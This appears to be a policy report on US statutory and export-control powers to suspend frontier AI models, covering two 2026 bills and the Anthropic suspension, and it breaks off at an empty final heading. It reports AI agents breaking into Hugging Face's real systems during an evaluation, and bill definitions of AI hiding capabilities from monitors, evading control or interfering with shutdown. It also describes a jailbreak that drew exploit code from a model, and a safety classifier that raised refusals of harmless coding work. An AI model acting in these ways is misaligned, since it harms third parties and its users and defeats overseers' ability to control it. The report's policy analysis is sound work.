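# Statutory powers to suspend or shut down frontier AI developers, and whether they survive political change

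## What a shutdown power is and how a change of government can undo it

A shutdown power is legal authority to order a frontier developer to suspend, restrict or end the development, internal use or offering of an AI system. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable models. Two bills introduced in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 would create such a power. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give it to the Secretary of Homeland Security, and the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) to the Secretary of Commerce. Congress had enacted neither by the start of December 2026.

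A shutdown power depends more on one person's decision than most safety rules do. A duty to publish a safety report binds a company even if the government does nothing, whereas a shutdown power has no effect until an official signs an order. That official works for a president whom voters may replace every four years, so the law can stay unchanged and still be useless when it is needed if the new administration is unwilling to use it.

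### What the term covers

Anadolu Agency explained when the "kill switch" bill appeared that the company would build and keep the means of stopping its own model, and the Department of Homeland Security could order the company to use them. The government would not have a switch of its own. The sponsors' announcement, Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), also lists the technical capability and the authority to order a shutdown separately. Either can exist without the other. A developer that can switch off its model in a minute has no duty to do so just because an official asks. And if a developer has published its model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can copy and run it. An order can then make the developer stop, but the developer cannot switch off everyone else's copies.

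Unlike a shutdown order, a fine punishes a violation, usually late. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary could impose a fine only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing, while a shutdown order would bind the company even during an appeal. Fines also help enforce orders. A company that defied one would face up to $20 million a day. For the smallest company in the bill's scope, with $500 million a year in revenue from the technology, 25 days of fines at that rate would equal the year's revenue. A company many times that size might choose to pay the fine and keep operating. The FRONTIER Act also has ordinary penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, which Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) lists separately from the emergency orders.

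A licensing law requires a developer to get government approval before it proceeds, whereas a shutdown power lets it proceed unless the government intervenes. Under Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, companies would need government authorisation to develop or distribute certain advanced models, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The bill also includes a shutdown power, which would let a new federal department order dangerous systems disconnected from the internet or made inoperative. The FRONTIER Act also provides for licences, but only for the outside organisations that would assess developers, not for models.

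When a government changes, it matters a good deal whether developers need approval to operate or may operate until officials intervene. Officials who dislike a shutdown power can simply leave it unused, whereas those who dislike a licensing law have to act to get around it, for example by approving applications they ought to refuse. Each of those approvals is a decision that somebody can criticise or perhaps challenge.

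An order also needs a target. The narrowest order cuts off customers' access to one model, but the company may keep running it internally. An order against internal use stops the company's own staff and software from running the model. An order against a training run halts the computation that produces a new model but does not affect existing models. The widest order stops the whole company from operating.

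Drafters can easily overlook the difference between releasing a model and using it internally. The AI Kill Switch Act covers a company only if it makes its technology available to third parties. But the breach that prompted the bill happened during an internal evaluation, when OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had not released one of those models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports both the breach and the bill's limits, which also exclude incidents inside structured testing. Anadolu Agency concluded that the breach would not necessarily have triggered the proposed law.

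Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act covers development, deployment and internal use, so the Secretary of Commerce could stop a training run or the use of a model that has never had an outside customer. Each order has to identify the model or models it applies to, and does not close the company. The current proposal closest to a power to close a company is the Sanders and Casar bill, under which a company could lose its authorisation to operate.

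### Statutes and executive orders

A federal statute starts as a bill, which a committee normally considers first. Both chambers of Congress must pass the same text, and the President then signs or vetoes it. Two-thirds of each chamber can override a veto. In the Senate, most contested bills also need 60 of the 100 votes to end debate. HPPR's *Energy permitting overhaul headed to Trump means faster reviews* (2026) describes how a nearly 500-page energy permitting bill passed Congress. The Senate voted to end debate on 9 November 2026 and passed the bill 62 to 33 on 19 November. The House passed the same text 249 to 176 on 1 December and sent it to President Donald Trump.

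The two shutdown bills had not got nearly as far. Broadband Breakfast reported at the end of November that the AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, though Lieu wanted it passed before the session closed. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act and might proceed without her Republican co-author. On 4 December, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported that Congress had no clear consensus on which core ideas could make it into final AI legislation. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

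Once a statute exists, the executive branch carries it out. Congress names a department or official to write the detailed rules, hire the staff and sign the orders. Courts settle disputes about whether that department or official stayed within the law. Congress sets the department's budget, generally year by year.

Statutes are hard to remove as well as hard to pass, because repealing one requires passing another. A party that wins the presidency but not Congress cannot repeal a statute by itself. Political control in the United States also changes in stages, because voters choose the whole House and about a third of the Senate every two years, and the President every four. For example, the November 2026 elections gave Democrats both chambers but left a Republican president in charge of every department that would have to carry out a new law.

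An executive order is a written instruction from the President to the executive branch. It needs no vote, but it must rest on authority from the Constitution or an existing statute, and the next President can cancel it with a signature. Executive orders also have limits. After President Trump issued one on state AI laws, Lieu's office objected that only Congress can set a national framework that displaces state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast.

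Executive Order 14110 shows how quickly an executive order can be revoked. President Joe Biden signed it on 30 October 2023. Among other things, it used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute about industrial supply for national defence, to require companies to tell the Commerce Department when they were training very powerful models and to share their safety test results. It gave nobody the power to shut a model down. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, without needing a vote in Congress. The Defense Production Act remained law, but the reporting instructions Biden had based on it were no longer backed by a presidential order.

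A new President could not cancel a statutory shutdown power on the first day in office, but could appoint the person who decides whether to use it.

### Five ways to lose the power

A shutdown power is durable if officials can still use it for its purpose after political control changes hands. To test this, suppose that a system dangerous enough to meet the statute's standard appears two years into an administration that never liked the statute. The power has lasted if someone still has the authority and staff to stop the system, that person would act, and the order would hold up in court. The statute's text must also survive, but that is easy to check and shows little by itself. The number of orders issued is a poor measure too, because an official who examines good evidence, finds no serious danger and issues no order has applied the law correctly.

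A shutdown power fails most visibly when Congress repeals the law, or keeps its title but removes much of its content. The permitting bill narrows several older laws this way. HPPR reports that it keeps the National Environmental Policy Act and the Clean Water Act but sets deadlines for federal reviews, reduces the scope of some reviews and limits when opponents can sue. Officials can sometimes narrow a law without Congress. Under the FRONTIER Act, a Commerce official could raise, by regulation, the amount of training computation that makes a model a "frontier model", and models below the new threshold would no longer be subject to a shutdown order. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security would update the definitions of covered companies and technology every year. Both bills set criteria for these changes, and the FRONTIER Act's criteria tie the thresholds to catastrophic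 risk. Flexibility is also useful because computing costs fall and a fixed threshold becomes outdated. Still, an official who wanted to cover fewer companies could lawfully start by using these powers.

Losing money or staff can weaken a shutdown power without changing the text of the law. A Secretary whose engineers have all left can still sign an order, but has nobody to judge whether a model is dangerous or whether the company obeyed. Some laws are vulnerable to this from the start. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, observes that the bill relies on a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to implement it, but creates that office in a single line of the definitions. That line would do little to stop a future Secretary who wanted to let the office lose its staff and funding.

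Non-enforcement is an official's decision not to apply a law that remains in force. Both bills allow it because they say the Secretary "may" issue an order, without requiring one. The Secretary's beliefs about AI risk matter as much as politics. In September 2026 President Trump called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* A Secretary who agreed with him would seldom find the "imminent catastrophic risk" that the FRONTIER Act requires.

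Outsiders can rarely prove that a government's inaction was deliberate. For example, Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, faced allegations of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Lau and colleagues report that lawmakers criticised the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, for not acting against it sooner. Commerce put the company on its export blacklist on 23 November 2026, about a year after the department's investigation had passed to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. The public record does not show whether Commerce delayed deliberately or the case was just slow.

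Political use is close to the reverse problem, because officials do use the power. An official might order a critic's model offline and leave a friendlier company's equally risky model running. A private threat might even be enough to make the company give way without an order. Some of the features that make a power useful for safety also make it useful for political ends. An order under the FRONTIER Act could apply to particular persons or uses, so the Secretary could block one dangerous customer and spare everyone else. The Secretary could also single out customers for reasons unrelated to safety. Later administrations would hold the same power, including ones its drafters might not trust.

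Courts can also defeat the power. If a judge finds that the Secretary acted arbitrarily, the judge sets aside only that order, and the Secretary can try again with better reasons, but a ruling that the statute is unconstitutional can end the power over all developers. A change of government raises the risk of losing in court because the Justice Department, which defends federal orders, answers to the President. A new administration can drop a defence or decline to appeal a loss. The FRONTIER Act limits court review in several ways but expressly allows the claim that "the structure or authority of the Secretary" is unconstitutional. A company facing a shutdown order would have strong reason to bring that claim, whatever the evidence about its model.

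## What the US government can already order under existing law

In June 2026, six weeks before the two shutdown bills reached the House, the Commerce Department forced two frontier models offline. It used the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a general statute on exports of goods and technology. The models came back online after 18 days of private negotiation, and no court ruled on whether the department had the authority it claimed.

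### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic released it only to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

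Within three days, officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had induced Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive reportedly took the matter to the Treasury Secretary (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Senior officials then asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to withdraw the models voluntarily, and he refused.

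On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it until further notice to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to two of its models. The requirement applied worldwide and included Anthropic's own foreign staff. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported from a copy of the letter that his stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models.

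The letter did not order a shutdown, and American citizens and permanent residents could lawfully have kept using both models. Anthropic switched them off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time and roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Its older models stayed available. The worldwide shutdown therefore resulted as much from a gap in Anthropic's customer records as from the government's authority. A developer that verifies its users' nationality could respond to the same letter by cutting off foreigners and continuing to operate in the US.

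Anthropic complied and disputed the risk on the same evening. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It said the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. In further tests Anthropic had run by the end of the month, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could reproduce the one exploit.

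These are a company's tests of its own product, and it had a large financial stake in the result. The government's side is harder to examine because officials published so little. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) relays the account of David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. Sacks said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that the letter was a last resort after Anthropic declined to fix the problem or pull the model. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House hearing in July that the department had acted on its own evaluation, not on a phone call. When asked who did the evaluation, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the department's AI testing body. But according to Anthropic, researchers at that centre tested both the old and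 the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is right, the two sides probably disagreed about how much one flaw in strong safeguards matters, and they had no agreed scale for measuring it.

White House officials at first wanted a guarantee that nobody could get around the guardrails on any of Anthropic's frontier models, which security experts thought might be impossible. They settled for much less, and on 26 June Lutnick let roughly 100 vetted US companies, federal agencies and national laboratories use Mythos 5 again. He kept the right to change that list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and said it blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also led to more refusals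 of harmless coding work.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and customers regained access to Fable 5 the next day. He wrote in his letter that Anthropic had committed to looking for and addressing security risks, working with the government on standards for current and future releases, and reporting malicious activity. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or if Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane, a law firm that had represented a customer suing over the order, noted that Lutnick set no criteria for reimposing it and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

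### How an export-control letter works

The Export Control Reform Act lets Commerce require licences for exports of civilian technology that could have military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes the detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations. The bureau usually publishes its rules, but it can also send one company a confidential "is informed" letter requiring a licence for certain transactions. The letter takes effect at once, without public comment, and the bureau had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Commerce can act alone in an evening because, as Kessler told the House hearing, these letters do not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

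Lutnick relied on two provisions, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A section of the Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation allows a licence requirement where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries of concern. The regulation is about particular countries, but the letter covered all foreign nationals, including Canadians and Britons. Mayer Brown found no precedent for a restriction that broad, though it accepted that the models' reported abilities gave the underlying concern some factual basis.

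It is less clear whether using a model remotely counts as an export. A customer sends a prompt and gets a reply, while the model's weights stay on the company's servers. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes the bureau's 2016 explanation that potential access to technology is not a release. The rule also excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Bureau opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 also treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not adequately cover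 it.

Commerce could reply that access may leak some of the technology itself, because a foreign laboratory can send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a practice known as distillation. Rozenshtein suggests that some of a model's answers could also count as technology if they help someone build tools for cyberattacks. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items. He thought the legal framework at least plausible on its face, but the Harvard essay called it a considerable stretch to treat a chat exchange as a release of technology. Rozenshtein's theory would most easily justify blocking dangerous answers. To justify a ban on all foreign access, the government would have to show that the company's filters do not work, which was in dispute.

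A company that thinks an agency has acted unlawfully normally sues under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges set aside arbitrary or poorly reasoned decisions. But in section 4821 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, Congress exempted the Commerce Department's export-control functions from that act's rulemaking and judicial-review provisions, with narrow exceptions. The previous export statute had a similar exemption. According to the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies administrative procedure, that exemption made licensing decisions final and barred courts from reviewing them.

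Despite the exemption, a company can still argue in court that an order violates the Constitution or that the department exceeded the powers Congress gave it. Judges usually accept the second argument only when the excess is clear, and a company cannot win it by showing that the evidence was weak. These limits on court review would make both sound orders against dangerous models and orders that officials gave for bad reasons more likely to survive a lawsuit.

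### The challenges in Congress and in court

Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to ask whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the Act requires for identifying an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also asked whether other public models had the same capability, whether officials had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem, under what conditions the controls would end, and who would decide. Ted Lieu, one of the signatories, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act five weeks later.

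At the July hearing, Kessler said that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, also raised concerns, asking whether Congress should be scrutinising the bureau's policies instead of paying for more enforcement.

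Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, had built its platform on Anthropic's models and employed Canadian developers in Canada. It sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June, asking a judge to cancel the directive, as The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reported. Its lawyers argued that the order exceeded the government's statutory powers. Commerce lifted the controls a week later and Legion dropped the case, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

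Anthropic was not a party to the suit. It was negotiating with the same officials and preparing to list its shares, so it had good reasons to avoid going to court. The legal theory behind the letter therefore remains untested, and Commerce can use it again. An order that lasts 18 days will often end before a judge considers whether it is lawful.

### Other federal powers

Most US sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). The President must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad. He may then regulate or prohibit transactions in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The Treasury's Russia sanctions already extend to some cloud services, so a ban on foreign customers using a particular model is at least imaginable. According to the Harvard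 essay, the legal basis for such a ban is even shakier than the export-control theory, partly because IEEPA does not allow controls on "informational materials". Federal judges relied on that limit in 2020 when they blocked President Trump's restrictions on TikTok.

In February 2026 the Supreme Court held, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. The President had relied on his power to "regulate" importation, but the Court found that this did not include a power to tax. The ruling is less of an obstacle to a ban on transactions, because the statute uses the word "prohibit". But courts would probably read IEEPA just as closely if a president used it, a law on foreign property, to build a licensing system for domestic AI. IEEPA also provides no authority where the developer, its customers and the danger are all American.

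The Defense Production Act is a weaker fit for a shutdown. It lets the President make companies put defence contracts first, and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. Nothing in it, including the information-gathering power behind President Biden's reporting rule, plainly authorises an order to stop offering a product. A president might try to deprive a training run of computing capacity by allocating that capacity to defence work, but this would be a novel use, and the Act is much better suited to making a reluctant company supply something. Most of these powers also expire unless Congress periodically renews them.

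The Defense Department has a narrower power, which it used against Anthropic in early March 2026. It designated the company a "supply chain risk" after Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The military had to stop using Claude, and defence contractors could not use it in government work (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Such a designation takes away customers but leaves the model available to everyone else.

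Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two procurement statutes with different routes for judicial review. In March, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that Anthropic was likely to show that officials had punished it for its public stance. In April, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. Both cases were still going on in late June, according to The Next Web. The San Francisco ruling should worry anyone drafting a shutdown law, because a company that officials have publicly attacked can bring the same retaliation claim against a shutdown order, however dangerous its model is. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth openly celebrated the June export letter in a post that Anthropic's lawyers could have cited in court.

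Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, set up a voluntary arrangement in which developers may give the government access to their most powerful models up to 30 days before release. It also told agencies to devise classified tests for deciding which models count. The order added no compulsory power and expressly disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The export letter, sent ten days later, made the arrangement less voluntary in practice. Kessler told the House hearing that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the order's path. By then OpenAI had restricted its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of approved organisations at the White House's request, which OpenAI had not planned to do.

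### How well the old powers would last

Export control is durable in one respect, because Congress is unlikely to repeal it. Congress passed the 2018 Act in President Trump's first term, President Biden used it against chip sales to China, and President Trump has now used it against AI models. Officials also need it for semiconductors, aircraft engines and much else, so an administration that wanted no AI regulation at all would still keep the law and the bureau. The controls could survive even if the law lapsed. When the previous export statute expired in 2001, presidents kept its regulations running for 17 years by declaring emergencies under IEEPA.

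Officials might not use the Act against a dangerous AI system. It sets no level of AI risk at which anyone must investigate or act, and officials have to describe the danger as a problem of foreign access. That description fits a model that could help Chinese intelligence break into networks, but it fits a loss of control inside an American data centre very poorly. In the Hugging Face breach, an export letter could have barred foreign staff from OpenAI's models while their American colleagues kept running them.

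Orders made under this power are also easy to reverse. Lutnick imposed the controls and lifted them 18 days later, both times by letter. A successor could do the same on their first day in office, without publishing reasons, or could send a new letter to a different company. The bureau's use of its other powers also depends heavily on who is in charge. S&P Global reported in July that the bureau had added no names to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008, although it was asking Congress to more than double its enforcement budget.

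A new shutdown law would leave these powers in place unless Congress said otherwise, so an official who wanted to avoid making the findings the new law required could send an export letter instead. The FRONTIER Act would prevent this with a clause making its own procedure exclusive. Drafters who copy the clause give up the export letter as a fallback if a court strikes the new power down.

Anthropic has said it wants a statutory process in place of the letters. Two days before the order, Amodei called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. He wanted the government to have the power to block models that failed, with protection against political favouritism. On the night of the shutdown, the company repeated that officials should have this power under a statutory process that is "transparent,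 fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It also wants the rules to apply equally to its competitors, which is fair and also in its own interest.

Officials see less need for new rules. Kessler told the hearing that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". Speed and secrecy are reasonable in a case like this one, because a jailbreak can spread as soon as somebody describes it in public. Waiting for a hearing or publishing the evidence could cause the harm that the order is meant to prevent. That is an argument for acting without a hearing in the first few days and for withholding the technical details, but it does not explain why the criteria for lifting the order were also secret, or why Anthropic had no right to a hearing in the two and a half weeks that followed.

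## Writing the order: what triggers it, how long it lasts and who reviews it

Both shutdown bills would give a developer a published trigger, a right to contest the order and a court with clear power to review it, none of which Anthropic had in June. The AI Kill Switch Act is 15 pages long and deals only with shutdown. The FRONTIER Act is mostly about audits and transparency, but Section 8, which covers shutdown, takes up 17 of its 74 pages. The table compares the bills as introduced on 23 July 2026.

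| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, section 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Companies that operate an AI system built with over $100 million of computing, offer it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year | Any developer that has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, whatever its revenue |
| Trigger | A covered incident has occurred | Development, deployment or internal use of the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk |
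| Measures | Action proportionate to the incident, such as cutting off certain users, stopping the model from running or shutting it down | Suspending or restricting all or part of the model's development, deployment or internal use |
| Notice | None required | Notice and a chance to fix the problem and be heard, unless the Secretary explains in writing why there is no time |
| Duration | No expiry date | Provisional order: up to 45 days. Final order: 90 days, renewable on a fresh finding |
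| Burden of proof | Not stated | On the Secretary, who must show "adequate evidence" |
| Hearing | None on the order itself. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider | The company has 10 days to ask for one, and the Secretary must then rule within 30 days |
| Court | Federal appeals court in Washington, on a petition within 60 days | Federal district court in Washington, but only after a final order, except for constitutional claims |
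| Reports to Congress | One report per order, with no deadline | Each order within three days, and a report at least every six months |
| Penalties for defying an order | Up to $20 million a day, imposed by the Secretary after a hearing | Up to $10 million per violation per day, through a lawsuit by the Attorney General. Up to 10 years in prison for wilful violations |

### A past incident or a future risk

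Before an order can be issued under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security must consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence and determine that a covered incident "has occurred". There are four kinds of covered incident. The first is interference with a lawful instruction to shut a system down. The second is conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. The third is a system hiding a capability, intention or action from whatever monitors it or shuts it down. The fourth is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

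Of these, only the unintended conduct requires someone to get hurt. The Secretary could act against a model that had hidden its abilities from its monitors and done no damage. But if evaluators concluded that a model would probably help someone build a biological weapon, the Secretary would have to wait until an incident occurred. The Secretary might also hear about an incident late, because companies would have 15 days to report one after they became aware of it. That is reasonable for a considered account but too long for an emergency, so a drafter could require a one-line alert within hours and the full report later.

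The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary of Commerce act before any harm occurs. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. Falls in share prices do not count as damage. In the same incident, the model must also give help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user.

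The word "imminent" limits the Secretary's power less than it appears to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is itself only a chance of disaster, which can exist today even if the disaster would be years away. Read literally, the bill would let the Secretary suspend a model because of something it might do in the next decade. A judge might reject that reading, since the section is about emergency orders and "imminent" would then add almost nothing.

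Some of the bill's supporters seem to assume the narrower reading. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent checking of AI models, welcomed the bill but asked for tools to make companies close safety gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". The definition should state that the power allows early action or, if drafters want a true emergency power, how imminent the harm must be.

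To issue a final order, the Secretary must write down the facts and the main reasons. If the Secretary has published methods for judging such risks, the finding must include a technical assessment that applies them. Otherwise, the Secretary does not have to prepare an assessment, which makes it easier to act and creates an incentive not to publish methods. A deadline for publishing them would remove that incentive.

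The Secretary would also have an outside source of warnings. Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed independent verification organisation. If the organisation determined that a model's poor safeguards posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. Smaller frontier developers could receive an emergency order but would have no such verifier.

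### How an order starts and ends

If the Secretary of Commerce serves a provisional order on 1 March, the developer has until 11 March to ask for a hearing. If it asks on the last day, the Secretary has until 10 April to hold the hearing and rule, and the order lapses on 15 April at the latest. That leaves five days to issue a final order. A developer that asks on 2 March should have a ruling by 1 April, and the provisional order then lapses a week after the ruling unless a final order replaces it.

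The Secretary can issue a final order only while the provisional order is in force and, if the developer has asked for a hearing, only after ruling. If the Secretary misses the deadline, the provisional order expires on day 45 and the Secretary can no longer make it final. The Secretary also cannot issue a second provisional order against the same activity unless the facts are materially different.

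The AI Kill Switch Act has the opposite default. A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary of Homeland Security to reconsider an order, and the Secretary has five days to answer. If the Secretary does not answer, the request is refused. The order stays in force throughout. The bill does not specify when the Secretary must lift an order or what the company could do to get it lifted. Presumably the Secretary could lift it at any time without giving reasons.

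These defaults matter most when a new administration inherits an order it dislikes. The Secretary of Commerce could let a FRONTIER Act order expire by waiting at most 90 days, whereas the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to sign a withdrawal, which is more visible. Keeping a model suspended under the FRONTIER Act for a four-year presidential term would take a final order and about 15 renewals, each based on a new finding about current facts, and few officials would keep renewing the order unless they cared about the danger.

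An order without an end date also has a drawback, because a Secretary who shut down a company's model for political reasons could leave it off indefinitely without doing anything further. Expiry is therefore the better default, but 90 days is short for a danger that may need a year of engineering to fix. One compromise would allow longer renewals after the first and require the Secretary to publish the reasons for letting an order lapse. The FRONTIER Act already requires a decision to rescind an order to be published, but when an order lapses, the Secretary has to tell only the congressional committees.

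The bill also covers forms of evasion that the Kill Switch Act does not address. An order against one model would normally cover altered versions of it, and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. It would bind affiliates and successor companies, and anyone else who knew about the order and helped the developer break it, which could include a cloud provider. The Secretary could make the restriction last only until the developer installed a missing safeguard.

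### Closing the other federal routes

Section 8 would be the "exclusive means" by which any federal official, including the President, could limit a frontier model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. If an official acted on that ground without following the section's procedure, the developer could sue to block the action. Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the clause as applying to "any federal actor".

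The clause depends on why an official acts, which makes it easier to avoid. If Commerce sent Anthropic another letter like the one in June after the FRONTIER Act passed, it could argue that access by foreign military intelligence was an export problem and that section 8 did not apply. Anthropic would reply that the jailbreak was the real reason. It would help the company that the clause covers action taken "in substantial part" on catastrophic-risk grounds, but a judge would still have to look beyond the government's stated reason, which judges are often reluctant to do when officials invoke national security.

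Exclusivity also concentrates the power in the Commerce Secretary. If the Secretary refused to act, neither the Secretary of Defense nor the Secretary of Homeland Security could step in on the same ground. The clause might even block shutdown orders under the AI Kill Switch Act. If Congress passed both bills as written, a company ordered to shut down after a loss-of-control incident could argue that Homeland Security had really acted on catastrophic-risk grounds, and that the order was therefore unenforceable. The FRONTIER Act preserves another power only where the other law expressly refers to section 8. The AI Kill Switch Act contains no such reference, so anyone merging the bills would have to add one.

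### The Hugging Face breach under each bill

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach on 21 July 2026, two days before both bills appeared. Its agents attacked Hugging Face's real systems during an evaluation that, according to Broadband Breakfast, prompted them to attempt advanced exploits.

The AI Kill Switch Act counts an incident only if it occurs "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI could argue that everything its agents did was part of a structured test. The Secretary could answer that a test covers only what happens inside the test environment, which never included Hugging Face's servers. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its flaws, and the bill's definition supports the Secretary because it requires "a controlled environment". But OpenAI would rely on the phrase "other structured testing", which the bill does not define.

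Even without the exclusion, the Secretary would have to fit the breach into one of the four kinds of incident. The closest fit is loss of control, which requires the system to pursue a goal that the developer did not intend. OpenAI's lawyers would certainly point out that it intended the agents to exploit weaknesses. But it did not intend them to break into another company, so the Secretary has the stronger argument.

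The bill probably covers unreleased models, even though it is limited to systems offered to others. It defines covered technology only by the cost of the computing used to develop it, so an unreleased model can qualify, and selling to third parties is part of the test for the company. If "such technology" in that test means a company's large models in general, OpenAI qualifies through the products it already sells. If it means the particular model, the bill exempts unreleased models and those in their first months on sale, which earned nothing in the previous calendar year. The sponsors are very unlikely to have intended to exempt every new model, and a court would probably prefer the broader reading. Adding a few words to the definition would settle the question.

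The exclusion has a good purpose. Testers deliberately provoke deception and sabotage to study them, and companies would test less if each success could bring a shutdown order. But an exclusion limited to conduct that stays inside the test environment could protect that work and still allow an order when a model escapes.

The FRONTIER Act's trigger does not exclude testing, and it covers internal use. It lists cyberattacks carried out without meaningful human oversight and evasion of the developer's control. The harm threshold is harder to meet, because the Secretary would have to find that continuing to develop or use the models poses a material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of over $1 billion in property damage. The breach itself would not have to cause that much harm, but it would have to be good evidence that a later one could. A provisional order to keep the agents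 off the internet while OpenAI repaired its test environment would be much easier to justify than a long suspension of the model.

Supporters of the FRONTIER Act used the breach mainly as an argument for disclosure. A statement in the July announcement from Rep. Lori Trahan's office called the breach the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". In August, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and original cosponsor, sought new language on containing models and a September committee session to amend the bill (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

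### The June jailbreak under each bill

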